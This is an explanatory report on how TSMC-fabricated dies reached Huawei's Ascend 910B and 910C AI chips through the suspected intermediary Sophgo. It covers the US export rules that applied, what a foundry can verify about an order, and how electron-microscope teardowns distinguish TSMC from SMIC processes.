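# TSMC-made dies in Huawei's Ascend AI chips: how they got there, how a teardown found them, and what this means for verification

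## Background: how AI chips are made and why TSMC could not supply Huawei

In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI chip from the Chinese technology company Huawei, and found that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had made the processor inside. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported the finding on 22 October 2024. US export rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020, and both companies denied having done business with each other after the rules changed. The processors had reached Huawei through another company that ordered them from TSMC. Two days later, Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reported that TSMC had stopped supplying that company. Later estimates of how many processors reached Huawei range from more than 2 million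 (*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS) to 2.9 million (*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the semiconductor consultancy SemiAnalysis). Much of the AI chip production attributed to China had therefore taken place in Taiwan.

### From design to accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip, or a card that carries one, built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Several companies are involved in making one. Huawei designs its chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its own in-house. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, then makes them. Nvidia uses TSMC, as Huawei did until 2020.

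The foundry starts with a wafer, a round slice of silicon 300 mm across, and builds circuits on it in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch material away, deposit new material and measure the result. The foundry repeats the same circuit across the wafer, and each rectangular copy is called a die. The Ascend 910B die measures 665.61 mm², and CSIS estimates that about 80 fit on a wafer. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives 106, but the foundry loses the dies that overhang the round edge. It loses more to defects, and the share of dies that work is called the yield.

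Chip manufacturing technology comes in generations, called process nodes, which the industry names in nanometres. A smaller number means finer structures, so more transistors fit in the same area. TSMC's N7 and N7+ processes belong to the 7 nm generation, as does the N+2 process of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced foundry.

Once the wafer is ready, either the foundry or an outside packaging and test company (OSAT) hired by the designer cuts it into dies, tests them and seals the good ones into packages. The package of an AI accelerator also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the logic die so that data reaches it quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has warned that a foundry that does not control the packaging may not know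 what product its die ends up in. The finished packages go onto cards or modules, which go into servers. Huawei's Atlas 800 server, for instance, takes eight Ascend 910 modules.

Very few foundries can make the logic die for a leading accelerator. This makes die fabrication a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can control the whole supply. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. Export controls have kept these machines out of China, so SMIC has had to make its 7 nm chips with an older kind of lithography. As of early 2025, CSIS knew of only one plant in China with an active 7 nm line, SMIC's SN2 in Shanghai. CSIS put its output at 20,000 wafers a month and its yield at about 20 percent. At that point, SMIC was limited by a shortage of American tools for etching,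 deposition and inspection rather than by lithography. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, though that figure covers plants in three cities. Besides TSMC, the foundries outside China that CSIS thought Huawei might try were Samsung and Intel.

### The Ascend 910, 910B and 910C

TSMC openly made Huawei's first data-centre accelerator, the Ascend 910, which was in production in 2019. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* identifies the process as N7+, TSMC's 7 nm node with EUV. The main logic die measures 456 mm² and has 32 computing cores, while a smaller die handles external connections. TechInsights judged the chip impressive for a first attempt, with a peak speed within 20 percent of that of Nvidia's A100. After the sanctions cut off the supply, Huawei could no longer deliver systems with the 910,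 although customers could still rent time on it through Huawei's cloud service.

The 910's successor, the 910B, appeared in server products as early as 2022. Huawei never held a launch event for it and told Bloomberg that "Huawei has never launched the 910B chip". The Chinese AI company iFlytek nonetheless unveiled a server with the chip in August 2023, and the internet company Baidu ordered more than 1,000 units that year. The 910B has one main logic die, which is larger than the 910's and has fewer cores. Huawei also reworked the cores.

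Until the teardown, most people believed that SMIC made this die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compares photographs of the two dies, and its headline contrasts a 910 from TSMC with a "massively different" 910B from SMIC. This belief was reasonable because TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei, and in August 2023 Huawei had released a smartphone with a 7 nm chip that SMIC had made. US officials doubted that SMIC could produce such chips at scale, but that did not show who had made a particular die. Even after the news broke, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* argued that Huawei could not possibly have got so complex a design past TSMC through an intermediary.

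The 910C puts two 910B logic dies in one package, though accounts of it have differed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as a chip that Huawei had meant to be twice as fast as the 910B but then cut back to the same specifications, possibly because of manufacturing problems. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* withdrew the site's earlier view that the 910C had a single computing die, and XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* and CSIS also count two. The two-die account is better supported. This design affects any count of chips because each 910C uses twice as much logic silicon as a 910B and because packaging fails fairly often. About 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, according to CSIS's industry sources in early 2025.

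Huawei's flagship for 2026 is the Ascend 950. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, its two logic dies are about 400 mm² each, much smaller than the 910C's, which are about 665 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, since the 950 depends far more on Chinese manufacturing, whereas many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC.

### The 2020 rule against supplying Huawei

Two separate sets of US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei with these chips. One applies to Huawei as a customer, and the other to fast chips for anyone in China.

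In May 2019, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, which meant that companies needed a licence to send them US-controlled goods. TSMC kept making chips for Huawei in Taiwan, because US law covered a foreign-made product only if it contained a certain share of controlled American content or came directly from certain controlled American technology. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), an amendment that took effect on 15 May 2020, extended the law to more foreign-made products. A chip from a foreign foundry now needed a licence if Huawei or a listed affiliate had designed it and the foundry's essential equipment was a product of specified US technology or software. The equipment condition exempted few foundries, because advanced chipmaking depends on American tools.

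Foundries had until midnight on 14 September 2020 to ship chips they had already begun making for Huawei. Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) reported that TSMC took no new orders after May from Huawei, its second-largest customer. TSMC states in its 2020 annual report that it has shipped nothing to Huawei since 15 September of that year.

The May version still let Huawei buy chips that other companies had designed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) closed this gap on 17 August. From then on, the bar applied whenever a supplier knew that Huawei was the purchaser, a consignee or the end-user, or that the chip would go into any equipment that Huawei produced, bought or ordered. Whether the bar applied therefore depended on what the foundry knew about an order, not on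 whether Huawei placed it directly or through another company.

### The performance limits of 2022 and 2023

The performance limits apply to every customer in China, whether or not it is on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced them in October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Their stated aim was to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, nuclear weapons development and surveillance. The limits cover chips from foreign foundries that use US technology, including chips still on the wafer once the circuit's function has been determined.

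The 2022 version caught a chip only if it passed two thresholds together, one for computing speed and one for the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips (600 gigabytes per second). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the speed of its best chips and had slower links, and sold them in China legally for about a year. BIS therefore dropped the link threshold in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, and built the limits on a measure that it named total processing performance (TPP):

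TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. That threshold corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

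The original Ascend 910 can serve as an example of the calculation. Each of its 32 cores has 4,096 units that can each perform one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle, at a billion cycles per second. Together they can perform about 131 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, or 262 trillion operations, since each multiply-accumulate counts as two. TechInsights gives the speed as 256 teraflops (trillions of operations per second on numbers with a fractional part). Multiplying 256 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of 4,096, a little under the threshold. CSET gives the same chip's speed as 320 teraflops, which would put it a little over.

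XPU.pub estimates that the 910B performs about 25 percent better than the 910, which would put it at 400 teraflops based on CSET's figure for the 910. Tom's Hardware reports 780 teraflops for the two-die 910C, or 390 per die, so the two estimates agree well.

| Chip | Main logic dies | 16-bit speed (teraflops) | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 1 | 256 (TechInsights) to 320 (CSET) | 4,096 to 5,120 | 0.85 to 1.07 |
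| Ascend 910B | 1 | about 400 | about 6,400 | about 1.3 |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | 780 (Tom's Hardware) | 12,480 | 2.6 |

The lowest estimate for the 910B, which adds the 25 percent to TechInsights' 256 teraflops, is 5,120, so from November 2023 no foundry using US technology could legally have shipped it to any company in China without a licence. For the preceding year, speed alone does not determine whether a licence was needed, because the 2022 limits also depended on the chip's links. The bar on supplying Huawei applied throughout.

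BIS uses a second measure, performance density, to stop designers from avoiding the threshold by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. The 910B's die has a density of about 9.6. Half of it would have a TPP of 3,200 and the same density, so it would still need a licence unless its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

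### Why verification looks to the foundries

Verifying a limit on AI computing power, whether an export control or an agreement between states, requires finding out how many accelerators exist and who has them. Accelerators in use may be spread across any number of data centres, but their logic dies all come from a handful of plants, whose operators know how many wafers they have processed and by which process. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a similar reason in its 2025 rule for relying on the process node, which it called "immediately verifiable by the foundry". Performance is much harder for a foundry to establish, because it may be difficult to determine from a design file, and the contract with the customer may forbid the foundry to analyse the file at all. A foundry also cannot tell from a wafer who will eventually own the chips, so it has to rely largely on what its customer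 declares.

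## How the orders passed TSMC's checks

By most accounts, the customer whose declarations TSMC relied on was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Reuters named the company on 27 October 2024, citing two unnamed people. The news site The Information made the same accusation, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. Sophgo denies it. The orders raise two separate questions: whether TSMC could have known that Huawei was behind them, and whether it should have made such a powerful chip for any Chinese company.

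### Sophgo and Bitmain

Micree Zhan, a co-founder of the Bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, founded Sophgo in April 2019, according to Asia Times. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* gives the year as 2020. Sophgo designs general-purpose processors that use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. It also designs tensor processing units, which speed up machine learning. It says it has research centres in more than ten Chinese cities and in the United States and Singapore.

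Sophgo's AI chips carry the name Sophon, a line that Bitmain started. *Bitmain’s AI chips are real—and radioactive* traces the line from a 2017 chip on TSMC's 28 nm process to later ones on 12 nm. Other manufacturers build the chips into small computers that run AI models outside data centres. The fastest Sophon chip it describes performs 32 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 256 (32 × 8). The Ascend 910B has an estimated TPP of about 6,400, or 25 times as much.

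Sophgo has kept close ties to Bitmain, which held about 70 percent of the market for Bitcoin-mining chips in 2017. Zhan owns about 22 percent of Sophgo. He lost his posts at Bitmain in October 2019 in a fight with his co-founder, but won back control and returned as chief executive in 2021. Peddie notes that the two companies share internet domain registrations and that Sophgo used a Bitmain email address to write to a US regulator in 2023.

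TSMC had made chips for Bitmain since at least 2017, which may explain why Sophgo's orders drew little notice. Taiwan's economy ministry told the news agency AFP, whose report Fortune carried, that the customer was "an old client". The customer had been buying from TSMC since before the September 2020 deadline for cutting off Huawei.

The largest published figure for Sophgo's orders is about $500 million. It appears in a letter that John Moolenaar, chair of the US House Select Committee on China (2026), sent to BIS in August 2026. The letter takes the figure from SemiAnalysis, so it does not independently confirm it. Moolenaar wrote that Sophgo ordered the wafers in 2023 and 2024 "as if they were their own products" before diverting them to Huawei. TechSpot also reports that Sophgo gave TSMC the blueprints and suggested that they were its own designs.

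Orders on this scale were small for TSMC but large for a Chinese customer. *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor* (Pan, 2025) cites a forecast that TSMC's 2024 revenue would be $88.3 billion, including $10.4 billion from mainland China. If all $500 million had fallen in that year, Sophgo would have accounted for 0.6 percent of TSMC's revenue and nearly 5 percent of its mainland sales.

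Sophgo published its denial on the day of the Reuters report. It said it had "never engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and had broken no export control laws. It also said it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it was not involved. Bitmain issued its own denial a day later and reserved the right to sue media outlets that repeated the allegation.

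TSMC did not resume supplying Sophgo. After BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, TSMC would have needed a licence to do so. In October 2025, supply-chain sources told the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES that Sophgo's wafer orders had dropped to zero that year (Chen, 2025, *Weekly news roundup*).

### What is known about the route to Huawei

The evidence is strongest for the start and end of the route. TSMC made the die, and TechInsights found it in Huawei's accelerator. An unnamed Taiwanese official told AFP that on 11 October 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. The official said TSMC immediately stopped shipments to the customer and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities. TSMC's wording is more careful. According to Lee's *TSMC warns of limits of ability to keep its AI chips*, the company's annual report for 2024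 mentions a chip that "might have been diverted" to a restricted entity and does not name the customer.

The link to Sophgo is strong but less direct. Reuters' unnamed sources said that a die Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the Ascend 910B. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo on the Entity List three months later, which supports this account without proving it. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gave one set of reasons for all 16 companies listed that day, including that they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". This is a judgement about risk, and BIS did not state that Sophgo had diverted anything. In a press release, BIS accused companies including Sophgo of acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance Chinese chip production, a broader charge that does not mention these dies.

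Public records do not show how the dies changed hands. Reuters reported in October 2024 that this was unclear, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites anonymous industry sources who said that a third party ordered the chips and then had them shipped back, but gave no details. Moolenaar and SemiAnalysis state as fact that Huawei obtained the dies through Sophgo, but neither describes the transfer. It is therefore not known who paid for the wafers, who took delivery, or whether the dies passed through other companies between Sophgo and Huawei.

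Sophgo's denial is still hard to reconcile with a match between the dies. The Ascend 910B's die is a Huawei design with no other known use, unlike a standard chip, which a company could sell without knowing that it would later reach Huawei. If Sophgo ordered that die, someone must have given it the design, most likely Huawei or a company acting for it. Sophgo could have placed the order for another firm without knowing whose design it was, but this conflicts with the reports that it presented the design as its own.

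Chinese media have pointed to older ties between the companies. Asia Times summarises a TMTPost article that disappeared from the Chinese internet the day it came out. According to TMTPost, a Bitmain unit worked with Huawei in 2018 on a Bitcoin wallet for smartphones, and Sophgo's first legal representative was a former Huawei employee who left in 2021. Another Chinese outlet wrote in 2020 that Zhan wanted Bitmain to copy Huawei's management methods. This is weak evidence, because Huawei is a very large employer that many Chinese companies imitate, and none of these ties concerns AI chips or the years of the orders.

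### Other suspected intermediaries

PowerAIR, a company in Singapore, is the next strongest suspect. Pan, citing three unnamed people, reported in January 2025 that TSMC had ended its relationship with PowerAIR after a customer review prompted by the die in Huawei's processor. PowerAIR had no website, public telephone number or email address, and its registered main activity was engineering design and consultancy. It was set up only in September 2023, so it cannot be the "old client" that Taiwan's economy ministry described.

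BIS added PowerAIR to the Entity List on 16 January 2025, in the same rule as Sophgo. The rule's docket number contains the date 6 January, a few days before Pan's article appeared, so BIS had probably reached its decision on other information, although Lee describes the listing as following the article. Both BIS and Pan's sources may have drawn on TSMC's review. PowerAIR's orders from TSMC are not public, and nobody has publicly matched a Huawei die to one of them. The evidence supports a serious suspicion but does not show that PowerAIR supplied Huawei.

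The same rule lists Quliang Electronics, a packaging and testing company in Fujian province. ForexLive (2022) summarises a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Huawei was working with Quliang to build up its packaging capacity, and that Quliang was expanding quickly. Quliang could plausibly have packaged the TSMC dies, because it had a connection to Huawei and is on the same list as Sophgo, but this is purely an inference.

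The evidence against Bitmain is weaker than the evidence against Sophgo. BIS did not include Bitmain in the January 2025 listings, and TSMC kept supplying it, though Chen reports that its orders had halved by October 2025. Asia Times cites Richard Hu Weixing, a dean at the University of Macau, who wrote that mainland companies had previously used TSMC's factories and the Taiwanese packaging company ASE through two Bitmain units, IC Link and WiseCore. Hu does not connect those orders to Huawei. Taiwan fined both units in 2021, but for recruiting engineers without permission.

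Some accounts suggest that Huawei used a wider network of companies to obtain wafers. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers through Bitmain and Sophgo and through "many other established Chinese design firms", which they did not name. They also judged the quantity small compared with what SMIC was making for Huawei, a view that SemiAnalysis later reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a CSIS passage that also refers to "Huawei shell companies" in the plural. Outsiders cannot check these claims without the names of the companies or details of their orders. SemiAnalysis has also mentioned a rumour that Huawei continued to receive wafers after TSMC cut off Sophgo, but gave no evidence for it.

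Several other companies appeared in the news without any published evidence against them. After the teardown, the chip-design services firm Alchip denied any involvement with Huawei, according to DIGITIMES. TSMC's closer scrutiny of mainland customers also affected the AI chip start-ups Enflame, MetaX and Iluvatar Corex, but Pan does not report that anyone suspected them of supplying Huawei.

### What a foundry could see

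A foundry has several kinds of information about an order: the customer's identity, the declared performance, the design file, the die size, the transistor count and the packaging plan. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025, it explained why checks based on this information had been weak. BIS was describing foundries in general and did not say which check had failed in Huawei's case, so applying its explanation to Sophgo's orders takes some inference.

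**The customer's identity.** A foundry can search for a customer's name on the Entity List, but Sophgo was not on the list when it placed its orders, so a search would have found nothing. A name search cannot reveal a listed company behind an unlisted one, and BIS wrote that it had seen persistent attempts to get around the list through intermediaries and shell companies. The 2020 bar on supplying Huawei also depended on what the supplier knew, so an order with no visible trace of Huawei would have looked lawful under it.

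**The declared performance.** Sophgo was openly a Chinese company, so the performance limits applied to it whether or not Huawei was involved. If TSMC thought it could ship the die without a licence in 2024, it must have thought the die's total processing performance (TPP) was under 4,800, more than a quarter below the estimated 6,400. A foundry normally learns a chip's performance from the customer, and BIS warned that companies seeking to divert chips may misstate it. The performance Sophgo declared to TSMC is not public.

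Foundries continued to rely on such declarations for some time. In *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, Morales (2026) reported in November that a new BIS rule bars them from inferring a design's performance from the customer's specifications.

A foundry needs the customer's design file to make the chip, so it could in principle check the declaration against the design. BIS objected that contracts may forbid this and that the file may not readily reveal the chip's performance. The file describes the shapes of billions of transistors and wires. An engineer could look for the repeated blocks that contain the multiply-accumulate units, but peak speed also depends on the operating frequency, which the engineer couldn't determine from the shapes alone.

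A rough check is still possible despite these difficulties. TechInsights identified the 32 computing cores of the original Ascend 910 from the silicon alone. TSMC's engineers already had the design file, so they could presumably have recognised a large array of AI cores in it, if they were allowed to look. It is not publicly known whether TSMC's contract with Sophgo allowed this.

A foundry always knows the size of a die because it prints the die on the wafer. This die measured 665.61 mm², a size that few products outside data centres need. However, size alone does not trigger a licence requirement. It matters legally only for calculating performance density, which also depends on total processing performance (TPP), so a false performance figure would make the density false too.

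**The transistor count.** In October 2023, BIS gave foundries a more specific test, Red Flag 19. The agency's "red flags" are warning signs that a supplier must investigate before shipping. This one applied to any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, whatever performance the customer claimed. The foundry had to ask about the product's use, user and destination. If it still had doubts, it had to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

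BIS later concluded that the 50-billion-transistor threshold was too high, because chips with fewer transistors can exceed the performance limits. The red flag did not help foundries check what customers told them about those chips. The Ascend 910B's die may well have had fewer than 50 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100, also a 7 nm chip from TSMC, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm², or about 66 million per square millimetre. At the same density, Huawei's die would hold about 44 billion, but this is a rough estimate because density varies between designs. The red flag also came too late for any orders that Sophgo placed before the last months of 2023.

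Red Flag 19 applied only to products with both high-bandwidth memory and a high transistor count. Memory joins the logic die only during packaging, so a foundry that ships bare dies or whole wafers has to ask what the finished product will contain. Moolenaar's letter indicates that TSMC exported the dies for Huawei unpackaged. BIS described a similar danger, in which a customer could order a die just below the transistor threshold and have an outside company build it into a product that exceeds the performance limits. The Ascend 910C joins two of the dies in one package. On the rough estimate above, each die would have fewer than 50 billion transistors, while the package would have nearly 90 billion.

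TSMC could establish some facts for itself, such as the customer's name and country, the process node and the size of the die. But whether the order needed a licence depended on the chip's performance and on who would receive it, and for both TSMC relied largely on what Sophgo told it.

### Whether TSMC should have noticed

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the US think tank RAND, argues that TSMC should have refused the order whether or not it suspected Huawei. He told Reuters in April 2025 that because the design was for AI applications, TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion to a company such as Huawei (*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, Reuters, via Claims Journal). Sophgo's disguise does not rebut this argument, because Sophgo never hid that it was Chinese.

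Heim's argument is stronger for 2024 than for most of 2023. Until November 2023, a fast AI chip with slow links to other chips, such as Nvidia's A800, could legally go to China, so an AI design from a Chinese customer was not enough to show that the order was illegal. After that, processing speed alone could require a licence, and a large AI die on a 7 nm process was an obvious candidate for one. Less powerful AI chips were still legal, so TSMC had to judge the chip's performance, and Heim's argument depends on how clearly the design revealed it.

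TechSpot takes a position between Heim's and TSMC's. It accepts that TSMC could not have known the die would end up with Huawei, but argues that the order should have raised suspicion because the die was complex and expensive, while the customer, Sophgo, was a small company best known for its connection to a maker of mining hardware. The modest performance of Sophgo's earlier chips supports this view. Patel and colleagues are harsher and blame TSMC's "weak end customer checks".

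TSMC had also made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* reports that the chip Sophgo ordered closely resembled that processor. If so, TSMC might have recognised it by comparing the two design files. But the resemblance was probably limited, because Huawei had changed a lot between the two dies. A comparison would have needed engineers who looked for similarities in the architecture, and a contract that let them do so.

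TSMC found that one customer's chips had reached Huawei, which undermines Tom's Hardware's initial view that such a disguise was impossible. But if a Huawei accelerator is as easy to recognise as Tom's Hardware assumed, TSMC has more to explain about how the orders passed its checks.

TSMC's defence is that a foundry can see little of what happens to its chips after they leave the factory. In its 2024 annual report, published in April 2025, it wrote that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products. It said that this makes it harder to prevent unintended uses and diversion by third parties, and that it could give "no assurance" against future compliance problems. As an ordinary example, Lee notes that Qualcomm and MediaTek order phone chips from TSMC that end up in phones from Xiaomi and other companies. TSMC also told Reuters that it was cooperating with the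 US Commerce Department. It repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020, which can only be true of direct sales, given what TechInsights found.

This defence is stronger against the charge that TSMC should have identified Huawei than against Heim's argument. A foundry can ask whether a chip is too fast for a customer in China without tracing it to its final user. Limited visibility is not a complete excuse for failing to identify Huawei either. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it knows. The dispute therefore depends on what TSMC's staff saw in the order and what they asked Sophgo, neither of which is public.

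In TSMC's defense, BIS acknowledged that its red flags and technical guidance had not fully enabled foundries to determine whether a chip exceeded the limits. A foundry that followed that guidance could have missed a die with 44 billion transistors. But the guidance was a minimum, and TSMC could have asked BIS about an unusual order or turned it down. On the public evidence, TSMC probably could not have traced the order to Huawei from the paperwork, but it had good reason to question whether it could legally make a die of this size and type for Sophgo. The US government has not publicly settled the matter. In an August 2026 letter, Moolenaar still described a $1 billion penalty against TSMC as "potential".

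TSMC identified the customer soon after the teardown. Asia Times dates TechInsights' report on the die to 9 October 2024, and according to the Taiwanese official, TSMC made its discovery on 11 October. The search may have taken longer than two days, because TechInsights may have contacted TSMC before publishing. TSMC already held the information it needed to connect the die to an order, but until the teardown it had no die from a Huawei product to check against that information.

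## How a teardown identifies the factory that made a die

Each foundry develops its own manufacturing process, and its customers have to design their circuits to fit it. Chips made with the same process therefore share the same basic dimensions, whoever designed them, while a rival's chips of the same generation usually differ. An engineer can measure these dimensions on an unknown die and compare them with those of dies from known factories. The differences are often only a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), so measuring them requires an electron microscope and destroys the chip.

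### From the product to the microscope

A teardown begins with buying the product. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone reached TechInsights' laboratory in Ottawa less than a week after it went on sale in China, according to Hutcheson's *Huawei Strikes Back*. Data-centre hardware is harder to find. To examine the Ascend 910B, TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, an accelerator card for which Huawei had published no documentation, according to heise online's *Surprise*. In October 2025 China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list, as Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process* reports. The listing may make it harder for the firm to buy Chinese hardware.

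The later steps are easiest to follow in a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a recent Huawei phone chip. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes the teardown in unusual detail. STEEL is a laboratory in Oregon that SemiAnalysis set up to compete with TechInsights.

Engineers can count the dies in a package and estimate their size before opening it by using computed tomography, which combines many X-ray pictures into a three-dimensional image. The STEEL Team used it to estimate the size of the memory dies in one version of the phone, and the result was consistent with a known process of the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Packages also carry printed codes, one of which dated the packaging of the CXMT memory to week 45 of 2025.

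The engineers then strip away the epoxy that seals the package and photograph the bare die. The photograph shows the floorplan, which is the position and area of the processor cores, memory and connections. The die and package usually carry codes that identify the design. TechInsights lists the processor of the original Ascend 910 as the Hi1980. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall* reports that a later phone chip, the Kirin 9020, has the code Hi36C0 on its package and WH231203 on its die. A foundry prints the markings on a die with the same masks (the stencils for the lithography machine) as the circuit, so every die from one set of masks has the same marking. The marking can help to identify the design, but it does not show when a particular die was made.

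A chip's transistors lie beneath layers of metal wiring. The Kirin 9030 has 14 such layers, numbered M0 to M13 from the bottom up. To reach the lower layers, engineers grind, polish or etch the chip away one layer at a time, photographing each. They can also work from the back. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues milled their chips from the back, etched away the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed underside with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface.

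Such photographs show the layout of the structures but not their height or how they are stacked. To see these, engineers cut a very thin slice out of the die and look at it from the side in a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through the slice. In a 7 nm transistor, current flows through a thin upright ridge of silicon called a fin, and a metal strip across it, called the gate, switches the current on and off. The STEEL Team cut slices in two directions at right angles. One shows the fins and the even-numbered metal layers, and the other shows the gates and the odd-numbered layers.

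A typical image is 562.5 nm wide, enough for only about ten gates, so it is easy to misjudge where on the chip a cut has landed. The STEEL Team cut into what they took to be the logic of the graphics processor and found an odd pattern, with three fins of one type and five of another in each row. They then used energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS), which identifies chemical elements by the X-rays they give off under an electron beam, and found that the cut had gone through a block of memory next to the logic.

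### Measurements that separate TSMC from SMIC

A process name such as "7 nm" is of little help because it is a commercial label and, as WikiChip notes, does not describe any part of the transistor. Engineers mostly measure pitch, the distance from one structure to the next of the same kind. They also measure the height of the standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that designers assemble into logic. All cells in a row have the same height, and a process usually offers only one or a few heights. The area of the cell that stores one bit in the chip's built-in memory (SRAM) is also useful, because foundries optimise this cell heavily and repeat it millions of times.

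The table compares TSMC's N7 with SMIC's N+2. Most of the N7 values come from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*, which gives the dimensions in actual products such as Apple's A12. These are slightly larger than the ones TSMC had presented at a conference. For N+2, the STEEL Team and colleagues state the cell height, but they give most of the other dimensions as changes between N+2 and its successor, N+3, so the N+2 values have to be calculated. For example, N+3's gate pitch is 57 nm, 9.5 percent less than N+2's, so N+2's is 57 ÷ 0.905 = 63 nm.

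| Measurement | TSMC N7 | SMIC N+2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm (dense cells), 64 nm (fast cells) | 63 nm |
| Cell height | 240 nm (dense), 300 nm (fast) | 252 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 57 nm in dense cells | 42 nm |
| M2 pitch | 40 nm | 42 nm |
| M3 pitch | 40 nm | 44 nm |
| Densest SRAM cell | 0.027 µm² | about 0.032 µm² |
| Transistors per mm² (dense cells) | 91 million | about 93 million |

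WikiChip Fuse lists N7's M1 pitch as 40 nm, the smallest pitch in its table of design rules. But the STEEL Team found one M1 line per gate on N6, a later TSMC process that kept most of N7's dimensions, and indicates that N7 has the same ratio, which puts the lines 57 nm apart. The last two N+2 values are estimates based on how much memory and logic shrank between N+2 and N+3.

Neither transistor density nor M0 distinguishes the two processes, and the 2 nm difference in M2 is too small to rely on. When the STEEL Team measured M2 on a known N6 chip, they got about 43 nm instead of the expected 40 nm, probably because the wires in that area were sparse.

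Gate pitch is more useful, but only together with cell height. A gate pitch of 63 or 64 nm could mean either SMIC's N+2 or the fast cells of TSMC's N7, which a designer might well choose for a processor that needs speed. Cell height distinguishes the two, since N7's fast cells are 300 nm tall and N+2's are 252 nm.

The clearest difference is in M1, where SMIC fits three lines into the space of two gates, while N7 has one line per gate. But TSMC also used the three-to-two ratio on N7+, the process on which it made the original Ascend 910. An engineer who finds this ratio therefore still has to rule out N7+ by other means.

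Fin pitch shows why published values are not enough. WikiChip Fuse gives 30 nm for N7. The STEEL Team write that the usual figure for N7's dense cells is 33 nm, and they measured 34 nm on the N6 chip. Jones (2022) reports in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* that SMIC's first 7 nm process, N+1, has a larger fin pitch than TSMC's 10 nm process, which has a pitch of 36 nm. The gap between the foundries is only slightly wider than the disagreement over N7.

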